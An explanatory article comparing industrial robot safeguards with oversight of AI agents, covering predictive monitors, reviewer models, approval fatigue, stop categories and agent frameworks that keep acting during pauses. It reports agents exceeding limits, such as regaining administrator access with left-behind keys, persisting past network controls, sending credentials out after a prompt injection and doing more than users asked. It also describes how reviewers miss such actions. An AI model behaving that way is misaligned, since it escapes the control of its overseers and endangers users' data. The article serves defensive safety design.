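A monitor that recognises only forbidden actions may warn too late. Researchers have therefore built monitors that estimate whether an agent's current actions will lead to harm. *ProbGuard* uses the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and going to the front door for a parcel are each safe, but together they can lead to a fire.

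Experts first describe the robot's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The software then counts, in recordings of earlier runs, how often each situation led to each other one. In the example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 observed steps, or about 17%. These frequencies form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next situation depends only on the present one. From it the monitor calculates *P*<sub>safe</sub>, the probability that the robot will never reach the forbidden situation, and intervenes if

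*P*<sub>safe</sub> < θ

where θ is a threshold that the operator chooses. If *P*<sub>safe</sub> is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, the monitor intervenes while the robot can still go back and turn off the stove.

*ProbGuard* tested the method on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either halted the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
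|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Halting the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten. The warning in the prompt prevented more unsafe outcomes than halting at a threshold of 0.5, and the agent completed more tasks. But the warning worked only because the model usually followed it, so it cannot replace a halt where the harm would be serious.

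The warning times come from simulated drives by software that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor warned of a collision or traffic violation up to 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. At 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. The longer warnings are weak evidence that the monitor can predict these events, because a monitor that always raises an alarm will raise it early.

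With up to 32 possible situations, the calculation adds less than 50 milliseconds to each of the household agent's decisions. The main weakness is the description of the situation, because the probabilities will be wrong if the experts leave out a relevant fact. The team also learned each model from only 30 recorded runs, although by its own analysis a formal guarantee in the household tasks requires at least 530.

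Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, borrow more directly from robot control. They start with a *failure margin*, a number that measures the distance to harm and becomes negative once harm has occurred. For a shopping agent with a budget, the margin is the budget minus the total in the cart. They then define the value *V* of a situation as

*V* = max<sub>behaviour</sub> ( min<sub>time</sub> margin )

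The inner part measures how close a given way of behaving would ever come to failure, and the outer part picks the best way of behaving. If *V* is negative, failure is already unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

One of the team's shopping tests shows how easily this point can pass unnoticed. The cart held seven items worth $469.89, the budget was $50, and the agent could remove only five items before checkout. The agent, an unaided Llama model, first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. The total fell each time, so a simple monitor would have shown steady progress. But after the third removal, the cheapest two items left cost $50.99 together, so the agent could no longer meet the budget, and it finished $68.98 over.

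To prevent this, Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model in simulation to estimate *V* and to suggest a safe replacement for a risky action. With this guardrail, seven of eight starting carts ended within budget, compared with five of eight for the unaided Llama model. GPT-4o also kept seven within budget without special training, and eight carts are too few to show which method is better. The driving results are stronger. The guardrail brought a simulated car safely to its goal in 77.3% of drives, close to the 85.2% for a version given the exact state of the simulated world. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%.

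The team also tested a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. Adding a capable recovery driver barely improved the success rate, because the monitor gave its warning when the car was already too close to turn away. A robot's safety scanner fails in the same way if it detects a person only once they are within the robot's stopping distance.

Neither project tested its monitor on an agent that could delete databases or break into networks. Pandya and colleagues' method needs a simulator that reliably reports whether harm has occurred, and they acknowledge that many kinds of agent work have no such simulator. *ProbGuard* needs experts who can say in advance which facts matter. Before the July incident, those experts would have had to realize that agents could communicate through directory names in a package service.

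### What an agent's operator cannot measure

Speed and separation monitoring only partly carries over to agents. A scanner can measure how far a person is from a robot arm, but nothing comparable measures how far an agent is from doing harm. Money is the closest measure, as the shopping example shows, but the total was misleading without the number of removals left. An operator could count the systems between an agent and the customer database, but one stolen password can cut that count from four to one in a minute, whereas a person walking towards a robot has to cover all the ground in between.

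The robot formula also depends on knowing how fast people walk. Nobody knows an agent's top speed, which may rise when the company adopts a new model or when the agent starts other agents. A figure from a past incident, such as the 13 hours at Hugging Face, is therefore a poor estimate of *T*<sub>harm</sub> for the next one. A company can cap an agent's speed with a rate limit, but only on systems it controls. In July, agents ran programs on Hugging Face's servers, where none of OpenAI's limits applied.

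Some harm also appears long after the action that caused it. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access the same day without repeating the earlier agents' work. Stopping an agent does not remove what it has left behind, so staff also have to search for new accounts, copied keys and altered files before treating the intervention as complete. If an agent can publish software or send data to outsiders, even a thorough search may come too late, so the operator should hold those actions for approval from the start.

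## Choosing how people and the machine share the work

Holding a risky action for approval helps only if somebody examines the request. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Robot engineers also have to decide what people should do while a machine is running, but their methods depend less on anyone paying attention.

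### Automatic and manual mode

In automatic mode, a robot runs its program without anyone directing it. OSHA calls for every safeguard to be on in this mode, so the box-stacking cell runs normal production with its gate closed.

Manual mode is for jobs that someone has to do beside a powered arm, such as teaching it a new route or tracing a fault. A trained worker moves the arm with the teach pendant, often from inside the fence. Because some of the safeguards for automatic mode may be off, the arm is limited to 250 millimetres per second and moves only while the worker holds an enabling device.

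The speed limit gives the worker time to react. A worker might need half a second to respond to an unexpected movement. The arm in the separation example then takes another 0.1 seconds to react, and it brakes from 1 metre per second in 0.4 seconds. At 1 metre per second, it would travel 80 centimetres before stopping. At 250 millimetres per second, it would travel about 16 centimetres.

### The enabling device

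An enabling device is usually a switch on the pendant with three positions: released, half pressed and fully pressed. The robot can move only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position, and it stops if the worker lets go or squeezes hard.

Releasing the enabling switch and clenching it both have to stop the robot, because a frightened worker may do either. A worker pinned against a post by the arm may be unable to open their hand, and with a two-position switch, a clenched hand would keep the arm moving. In one of OSHA's example accidents, an arm moved unexpectedly during programming and struck a worker. The possible causes include the lack of a pendant with an enabling device.

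The device can't detect whether the worker is watching, since someone can hold the switch and look away. But if the worker faints, panics or walks off, the robot stops without the worker having to decide to stop it.

### Hand guiding, standstill and single point of control

In *hand-guided control*, the worker steers the arm directly while holding down a control that stops the arm when released. OSHA gives the example of loading a heavy box onto a truck. The robot carries the weight but moves only where the worker guides it.

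In a *monitored standstill*, the arm stays still with its power on while a person is nearby, and any movement of the arm triggers an immediate stop. Keeping the power on lets work resume sooner and reduces wear on the electrical parts.

*Single point of control* means that while one control station is in charge of starting the robot, no other station can start it or override the first. A technician inside the fence needs to know that a colleague at the main panel cannot start the arm. OSHA describes a worker who accidentally tripped a power switch while someone else was servicing a robot, and the arm struck the second worker's hand. Somebody should have locked the power off. Single point of control guards against similar mistakes when the job requires the power to be on.

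Older guidance listed four techniques for letting people and robots share a space. ISO's 2025 edition keeps three of them under collaborative applications and lists the fourth with the safety functions.

| Older technique | What it does | Place in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-rated monitored stop | Keeps the arm still while a person is present | Safety function, now called monitored standstill (clause 5.5.8) |
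| Hand guiding | Lets a person steer the arm | Collaborative applications (5.14.4) |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Stops the arm before a person reaches it | Collaborative applications (5.14.5) |
| Power and force limiting | Keeps any contact harmless | Collaborative applications (5.14.6) |

The change makes sense because integrators never used the monitored stop alone. It supports the other three techniques, for example by keeping the arm still until a worker takes hold to guide it.

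### How the modes of agents compare

Current coding agents offer four main ways of sharing the work. The agent can read files and propose changes without making any. It can ask a person to approve each action. It can run automatically while a second model reviews its actions. A person can also interrupt the agent and take over.

| Robot | Agent | Same function? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode behind a closed gate | Automatic running inside a sandbox | Yes, as long as the sandbox holds |
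| Monitored standstill | Planning without acting | Yes, if the harness blocks every change; no, if only the prompt forbids changes |
| Enabling device | Approval of each action | No, because an approved action continues without the person |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Second model as reviewer | Partly; both work without a person, but a scanner measures a distance and a reviewer interprets a request |
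| Hand-guided control | Person taking over | Only if the agent does nothing except what the person directs |
| Single point of control | One person in charge of the session | Partly, because an agent may also follow instructions in what it reads |

Taking over looks most like hand guiding when a user interrupts the agent and then dictates each step. But the resemblance is superficial if pausing the agent doesn't stop the processes it started earlier.

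A single point of control is harder to achieve for an agent than for a robot. A robot controller can ignore every start button except one. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, so it may obey a command that an attacker has hidden in the page. This attack is called *prompt injection*.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 such attacks ten times each. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when the agent had full access, and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's reviewer model on. None succeeded against three Claude models with a reviewer, but those models resisted nearly all the attacks without one, so few were left for the reviewer to stop. The test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

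### Why approving a prompt is different

An approval prompt resembles an enabling device in that the agent waits if the user leaves the room. It differs when the user is present but not reading, because a click made out of habit still lets the agent proceed. A worker has to keep holding an enabling device, and loosening their grip stops the robot, even partway through a movement. A user clicks once and the command then runs at full speed, so a deletion may finish before they realise what they approved.

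The person controlling a robot with a pendant might be hit by its arm, whereas a user who approves a software agent's bad command often puts someone else's data at risk.

Anthropic's figures suggest that users often approve prompts out of habit. Its earlier post *How we contain Claude across products* reported that users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention to each one as prompts increased. Gomes and McPeak, who work on Cursor's coding agent, also found that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

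Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't paying attention. A study Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through each coding session, the research vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

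The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment built for the study, so they had little to lose. An engineer guarding a company's live database would probably do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it supported the company's decision to make automatic review the default. Even so, 13.6% is so low that a company would need good evidence about its own staff before relying on them to catch dangerous commands.

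Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either turned the prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

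That may be right, but it is little evidence of whether they catch dangerous actions. They interrupted most often to supply missing information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks. For agents built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

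### What a reviewer model can catch

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that checks every shell command, web request and attempt to start another agent. The agent can read and search without review. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because developers can check and reverse those edits later.

The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the reviewer checks it again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. For a bug fix that takes 200 actions, adding the second stage would reduce false alarms from 17 to about one.

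The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer that a deletion is safe, and text on a hostile web page can't reach the reviewer directly. But the reviewer can't check where the agent got the name of a file it wants to delete.

The second stage removes false alarms but also makes the reviewer miss more dangerous actions. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up code as permission to overwrite the project's history.

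After a block, the agent may try another approach, which gives the reviewer another chance to miss something. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeded would be

1 − 0.83<sup>*n*</sup>

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 43% for three attempts and 84% for ten. They are unlikely to be fully independent, but the calculation shows why repeated attempts are dangerous. Anthropic therefore stops the agent and hands the decision to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no person is available, it ends the session.

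In the study with paid testers, the reviewer model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have blocked 943. A person who merely clicks through the same prompts therefore adds almost nothing to a reviewer model.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

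OpenAI's preliminary finding is that its own reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run it tested. This is encouraging because those agents were capable and unusually persistent. But records of past actions cannot show what the agents would have tried after being blocked, and some had already kept looking for a way out after network controls stopped them.

A reviewer that checks for the user's consent also fails when someone has deceived the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending out the colleague's cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have prevented this. It has since told its reviewer never to approve sending secrets outside, even at the user's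 request, though a user can still leave the mode or run the command by hand.

### Why workers defeat machine guards

Factories have a longer record of people getting round safeguards. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports a German survey of about 1,000 safety experts and an investigation of about 200 machines. On average, the experts estimated that workers had permanently disabled 14% of protective devices and temporarily disabled another 23% (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006, *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*). According to DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, most of the affected machines were recent models with the CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets European rules. Old technology was therefore not the main cause.

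DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* reports a newer survey in which 839 people, mostly safety specialists, estimated that an average of 27.2% of machines have disabled safeguards, including 10% where they are permanently disabled. This survey covers many industries, whereas the earlier study covered metalworking, and both rely on estimates, so the problem may not have shrunk as much as the figures suggest. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to disabled safeguards.

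Respondents most often named fault-finding as the task for which people disable safeguards (63.3%), followed by setting up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). These jobs usually require someone to watch the moving machine up close. If the maker has provided no safe way to do that, the worker has a reason to disable the safeguard. Lüken and colleagues found that some machines had operating modes that were unusable unless someone disabled a safeguard, and that operators greatly underestimated the extra danger.

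People disable the safeguards that get in their way. In the newer survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers often or constantly disable movable guards such as interlocked gates. Only 14.9% said the same of light curtains and similar devices, which DGUV says workers find less of a hindrance. Where managers had tolerated the practice, respondents estimated on average that 33% of machines had disabled safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and about twice as many respondents reported accidents.

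Someone who turns off an agent's approval prompts has much the same motive as a technician who bypasses a gate switch. Both want to finish a job that the safeguard keeps interrupting. The agent's user can do it more easily, because the agent's maker often provides a setting for it, whereas the technician needs a tool or a spare part. Some machine suppliers have similarly explained how to disable a guard and provided the spanner.

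### Removing the reason to bypass

Workers still tamper with guards despite being told not to. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, attributes most tampering to flaws in the design of a machine's safeguards, which can make setting up, cleaning or troubleshooting difficult or even impossible. According to DGUV, manufacturers and operators now have a duty to prevent incentives to tamper. For robots, manual mode removes much of the incentive, because a technician who can move the arm slowly from inside the fence does not need to disable the gate to see what is wrong.

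For agents, the most effective equivalent is a boundary that makes most prompts unnecessary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes setting limits in advance and letting the agent work freely inside them. Anthropic reports that adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut the number of prompts by 84%. At that rate, a job that used to need 200 prompts would need 32, which is below the 50 after which the testers did worst. Having fewer prompts helps, but approval would still be an unreliable safeguard, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

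People also need to be asked questions they can answer. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of requests for individual permissions. The difference suggests that people think harder about a proposal in ordinary language than about one command in a long series. However, some of the rejections are surely about taste or scope rather than danger, and users might also approve plans without much thought if they saw dozens a day. Answerable questions matter even more for users who aren't programmers. Anthropic does not expect them to judge shell commands, so its office agent, Cowork, relies on an isolated virtual machine instead.

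When someone does need to lift a restriction, it should come back automatically. DGUV warns that permanently disabled guards are especially dangerous because they also threaten people who don't know the guards are disabled. Telling an agent never to ask again can likewise outlast the task that prompted it. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic ignores the broadest ones in Claude Code's automatic mode. A stricter design would cancel every such permission at the end of the task.

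The company can also lock the choice of mode, as Claude Code lets administrators do. Evidence from factories suggests this will work only if the permitted mode is good enough for the job. Otherwise, developers may switch to another tool. Anthropic says its customer Gusto adopted automatic review because tiresome prompts were pushing engineers to turn off permission checks entirely.

### A mode for each of the bug-fixing agent's tasks

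The bug-fixing agent can change modes between tasks, because the tasks differ in how much harm a mistake could do and in whether a person could recognise the mistake beforehand.

| Task | Mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause and propose a fix | Planning without acting, after which a developer approves the plan | A misunderstanding is cheapest to correct before any work begins |
| Change the code and run the tests | Automatic inside the sandbox, with no prompts | The agent works on a copy that the developer can discard |
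| Install a package from the vetted store | Automatic, with a reviewer model | Vetting may miss hostile code, but a person reading the package's name would too |
| Add a new package to the store | A person does it | The package crosses the boundary and may affect every later job |
| Deploy to the test server | Automatic, with a reviewer model | The data are invented and a snapshot can restore them, but other staff use the server |
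| Merge the fix and release it to customers | A person takes over | The agent has no credentials for this, and mistakes reach customers |
| Repair the agent itself | A developer directs each step | Normal safeguards may be off |

A routine bug would then require two human decisions, one about the plan and one about the finished fix. A developer can judge both, and would have time to do it properly with only two per bug. Trivial bugs could skip the plan review, since the developer will read the fix anyway. If the reviewer model repeatedly blocks the agent, it should refer the case to the same developer, who would see such requests rarely enough to treat them as unusual.

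This arrangement uses the reviewer only where the sandbox and the restricted credentials already limit the damage. Anthropic itself warns that the reviewer is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. That is a good reason to have a person approve the release to customers, provided the developer reads the change.

A developer tracing a fault in the harness may have to watch the agent act without its usual restrictions. The company could provide a repair mode for this, with a separate copy of the test server, a low limit on how fast the agent can act, and one developer in charge.

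That mode could also include a version of the enabling device. The agent's permission to make changes would expire every ten minutes unless the developer renewed it, and any other keystroke would pause the agent, much as clenching the enabling device stops a robot. Developers could come to renew it out of habit too, so the permission should cover as little as possible. But if the developer walked away, an agent making two changes a minute could make at most 20 before its permission expired.

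## Building the stop

In the repair mode just described, the agent stops when the developer walks away and its permission expires, possibly halfway through a change. Robot engineers decide in advance how a machine should stop and what condition it should be in afterwards, based on why it has to stop.

### Normal, protective and emergency stops

ISO's *Robotics* (2025) covers normal, protective and emergency stops in separate clauses. A normal stop is part of ordinary work, such as when an operator shuts down the box-stacking cell at the end of a shift. In a protective stop, a safeguard halts the arm, for example when someone opens the gate. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, usually with a red button, when the safeguards have not dealt with a problem.

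On arms made by Universal Robots, the emergency button brings the arm to a controlled stop and then removes power from the motors. The company tells customers to use the button only in emergencies. When a light curtain or scanner triggers a protective stop, the arm stops but its motors stay powered, and it can resume automatically once the way is clear. If every passer-by caused an emergency stop, the cell would lose so much time that operators would have a reason to disable the scanner.

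### What happens to the power

Machine standards also sort stops into three categories, according to what happens to the power.

| Category | What happens | Box-stacking arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may swing off its path |
| 1 | The controller halts the arm, then the power goes off | The arm slows down along its normal path, and then the brakes hold it |
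| 2 | The controller halts the arm, and the power stays on | The arm waits with the box in its gripper while a monitor checks that it stays still |

Category 1 is gentler than category 0 and avoids collisions with anything just beside the arm's path, but it needs the controller to keep working a little longer. Universal Robots therefore uses category 0 when a robot exceeds a safety limit or a safety-related part of its control system develops a fault, according to the company's *Glossary*.

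An emergency stop may be category 0 or 1, and the risk assessment decides which. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996) set this rule in the first edition of the emergency stop standard, and Elektor's *Functional Safety and its Application to Automated Industrial Cobots* confirms that the standard rules out category 2. Category 2 leaves the motors powered, so the arm can move again if its controller malfunctions, and a malfunctioning controller may be why someone pressed the button. By contrast, a manual from the sensor maker SICK, reproduced by ManualsHive, lists categories 1 and 2 for protective stops.

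A stop can remove power without cutting off electricity. ISO's examples include releasing a clutch, so that the motor turns without moving anything, and blocking the fluid that drives a hydraulic ram.

### How much one button stops

The *span of control* of an emergency stop is the section of machinery it stops. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the current edition, requires the designer to decide this in advance. In the box-stacking cell, a button that stopped the arm but not the pallet lift would be useless to someone caught under the lift. A button that stopped the whole warehouse would protect more people, but staff might hesitate to press it.

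The standard is meant to prevent hesitation. One human action has to be enough to trigger the stop, which has to override every other function in every operating mode. ISO also says that nobody should have to consider the effects before deciding to press, so the designer has to consider them all in advance. If a magnet holds a steel plate above the floor, for example, the magnet may have to stay on while everything else stops.

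ISO does not allow an emergency stop to replace other safeguards, because the stop works only if someone notices the danger and presses the button in time. If that takes three seconds, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 3 metres, which is the box-stacking arm's entire reach. At the Massachusetts ice cream factory, the co-worker ran to the button but was too late.

### When stopping is dangerous

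When the power goes off, brakes hold a floor-mounted arm in place, but a robot that balances on two legs may fall over. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company added an external safety controller to its humanoid robot, Digit. When communication between the two failed, Digit fell, which created a risk the company had not accounted for.

Agility then put a safety controller inside Digit and added a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled stop before its power goes off. Digit also stops this way if it loses communication. It still works behind barriers, partly because it could lose its balance. Agility is also helping to write ISO 25785-1, a separate standard for industrial robots that have to balance.

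A *safe state* is a condition in which a machine can be left alone without causing harm. For the bolted arm, this usually means power off and brakes on, but an arm that has pinned someone's hand to a table keeps it pinned after it stops. ISO therefore says that an emergency stop must not interfere with the means of releasing trapped people, and it does not require an emergency stop on machines whose risks one would not reduce. Digit has to reach a stable position before its power can safely go off, so its engineers have to design how it gets into the safe state as carefully as the state itself.

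### Three ways to stop an agent

The stop categories have close counterparts for software agents. A company may need all three.

| Category | For an agent | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cancel its credentials and kill its processes at once | The agent is deleting data or breaking into a system | Work stays half done |
| 1 | Accept no new actions, finish or undo the current one, then cut access | The agent is changing several things that have to match | Takes time and needs a reliable way to finish or undo |
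| 2 | Pass on no more actions, but keep its memory, files and access | A developer wants to ask a question or check a plan | The agent can act again if the pause fails |

Killing the agent's main process is not enough for category 0, because programs it started on other computers may keep running and other services may still carry out requests they have already received. Cancelling the credentials works more like disengaging a clutch, because the programs can keep running but can't affect anything that requires those credentials. Some services don't check for cancellation and accept a credential until it expires, so the company also has to block the agent's connections to them at a network gateway.

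In a category 1 stop, a separate program with its own credentials should finish or undo the agent's work, since someone may have stopped the agent because it was malfunctioning. The program should have a time limit of, say, three minutes. If it has not finished by then, the company can cut all access and accept the half-done work.

A pause should not serve as the emergency stop, because a paused agent keeps its access and only the harness prevents it from acting. Robot standards exclude category 2 stops from this role for the same reason.

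### The bug-fixing agent halfway through a deployment

Suppose the bug-fixing agent is deploying a fix to a test server made up of four computers sharing one database. The fix changes how the database stores phone numbers. The deployment program takes a snapshot, converts the database and then updates the computers one at a time. A developer presses stop after the program has converted the database and updated one computer.

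If the company stops everything at once, three computers are left running old code with a database in the new format. Some pages fail, and the old code may save phone numbers in the wrong format, which somebody has to find and correct later. This might waste an afternoon on a test server with invented records, but on a live system customers could lose orders.

With a category 1 stop, the harness refuses further requests from the agent, and the deployment program restores the old code and the snapshot. The program should undo the change rather than finish it, because the fix may be the problem. It needs its own credentials so that cancelling the agent's doesn't block the rollback. Restoring the snapshot erases any records staff have entered since it was taken, so it is best to close the server to users during a deployment.

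Pausing the agent would preserve its memory, which helps if the developer only wants to know why a fix for one bug changes the phone numbers, but it would leave the server in its mixed condition. When a robot arm stops, the arm is usually also the thing that has to be safe, whereas with an agent that is often a separate system. The team therefore has to define a safe state for every system the agent changes.

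A better design makes every intermediate state safe. The deployment program could set up the new version on four spare computers while the old version keeps running, store the phone numbers in both formats for a while, and then switch all users to the new version in a single step. Stopping the agent before the switch would leave the old version working, and stopping it afterward would leave the new one working. Anyone could then stop the agent at any moment without considering the effects, as the robot standard requires. This takes more computers and more programming, which seems worthwhile for a live system but not for a test server that the team can restore from a snapshot.

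Some jobs have no such neutral condition. If an agent has emailed 400 of 1,000 customers about a price change, stopping it leaves the other 600 uninformed, and nobody can unsend the first 400 emails. The stop categories therefore apply to agents only where someone has worked out how to finish or reverse the job.

### Knight Capital and the trading kill function

Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in its 2013 order against the firm, traced the loss to new code that staff had copied to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight no longer used, and incoming orders activated it. The function kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through, and it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

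Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. Going back to the previous version is often a sensible way to stop a faulty deployment, but nobody had confirmed beforehand that the previous version was a safe state.

EU rules that have applied since 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have a *kill function*. It must let them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, on any or all of the markets they use. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. In robot terms, the rules require an emergency stop and a choice of its span, meaning how much it stops.

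Cancelling orders would have solved only part of Knight's problem. The firm also had to stop its servers from sending new ones, and it already held billions of dollars in unwanted positions that could keep losing money after the software stopped. The SEC fined Knight $12 million over its inadequate risk controls. Adequate controls should have blocked the orders before they reached the market. A kill function is a useful precedent for agents because it shows that the law can require a stop for software, but at Knight even a good one would have been a backup to those controls.

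### Testing whether agents stop

Most developers build agents on a *framework*, a ready-made harness that comes with functions for pausing, cancelling and setting time limits. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these functions stop an agent from acting. Khan sets four conditions, which apply to actions with effects outside the agent, such as sending an email or taking a payment:

1. While the agent waits for approval, no action that the pause is supposed to hold back takes place.
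2. An action that a person has rejected never takes place.
3. When the agent resumes after a pause, no action takes place a second time.
4. Once the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout, the agent has no further effects.

The six frameworks were LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan wrote a minimal program for each test and used no language model, so the results depend only on the frameworks. Each program logged its actions, and Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure.

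| Framework | Acted during an approval pause | Repeated an action on resuming | Acted after cancellation | Acted after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No approval gate before actions | Not tested | Yes | Acted past the deadline, then reported the timeout |

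All five frameworks with an approval gate let an action run during the pause, because they can run several branches of a plan at the same time and the gate pauses only its own branch. Suppose an agent asks for approval to deploy a new version, and a parallel branch emails customers to announce it while the developer is still reading the request. If the developer then rejects the deployment, customers have already been told about a version that was never deployed.

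The cancellation failures are more limited than the table suggests. In the Python frameworks, they occurred when a tool ran on a separate thread, which continues independently of the main program. Three of those frameworks cancelled cleanly when Khan wrote the tool in a style that allows interruption. In LangGraph.js, cancellation failed even with that kind of tool. Whether "cancel" works may therefore depend on a programming detail that the person pressing the button doesn't know about.

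Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find out when the pause fails. All 577 actions on parallel branches in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same branch. Developers can therefore avoid much of the problem by putting each risky action directly after its own approval. But they have to know about the problem first, and Khan found no framework documentation that mentions it.

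### How often it happens with real models

Khan then connected four language models to LangGraph and ran each one 100 times on each of three tasks. In earlier tests, these tasks had led models to request a risky action alongside a harmless one. The approval request was on one branch and the risky action on another. The risky action took place during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18%. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and a DeepSeek model for none.

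Whenever a model produced the triggering combination, the action happened during the pause. A faster reviewer would not have helped, because the framework completed the whole step before anyone could respond. In a separate demonstration, a web request reached its destination about half a second before an automated rejection.

Khan chose the tasks to trigger the failure, so the 18% is not an everyday rate. On a customer-service benchmark by other researchers, GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 batches of requests that included a risky action, and none combined it with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o put two or more risky actions into the same batch nine times. In another test, Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that needed two risky actions, such as deploying code and notifying people, and it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Newer models may behave differently, but the weakness is in the frameworks, so any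 model that makes parallel requests can expose it.

Public reports offer some support. Khan found 13 incidents on the frameworks' issue trackers in which pausing, resuming or cancelling had failed. None of the reports described an action that took place while someone was deciding, although users might not notice such an action or might blame the tool for it.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's solution is a separate program called SoundGate. Before a tool acts, it sends the gate an identifier for the run and the action, then waits for permission. The gate holds actions that need approval and blocks any that a person has rejected, that have already taken place or that belong to a cancelled run. A leftover thread can keep computing after a cancellation, but the gate blocks its actions. When Khan sent the actions from the 1,200 runs through the gate, none took place during a pause.

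In 20 customer-service episodes, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes and typically added about a millisecond to each. A tool that cannot reach the gate does not act.

This result holds only if every action passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool acts without permission and nobody receives a warning. An emergency stop likewise fails to stop a motor that an electrician left out of its circuit. Khan shows that an operating system can reduce the risk by blocking a tool's network connections to anything except the gate. A forgotten tool then produces an error when it tries to act over the network. Files and memory that programs share need separate controls, and Khan tested these methods only on Linux.

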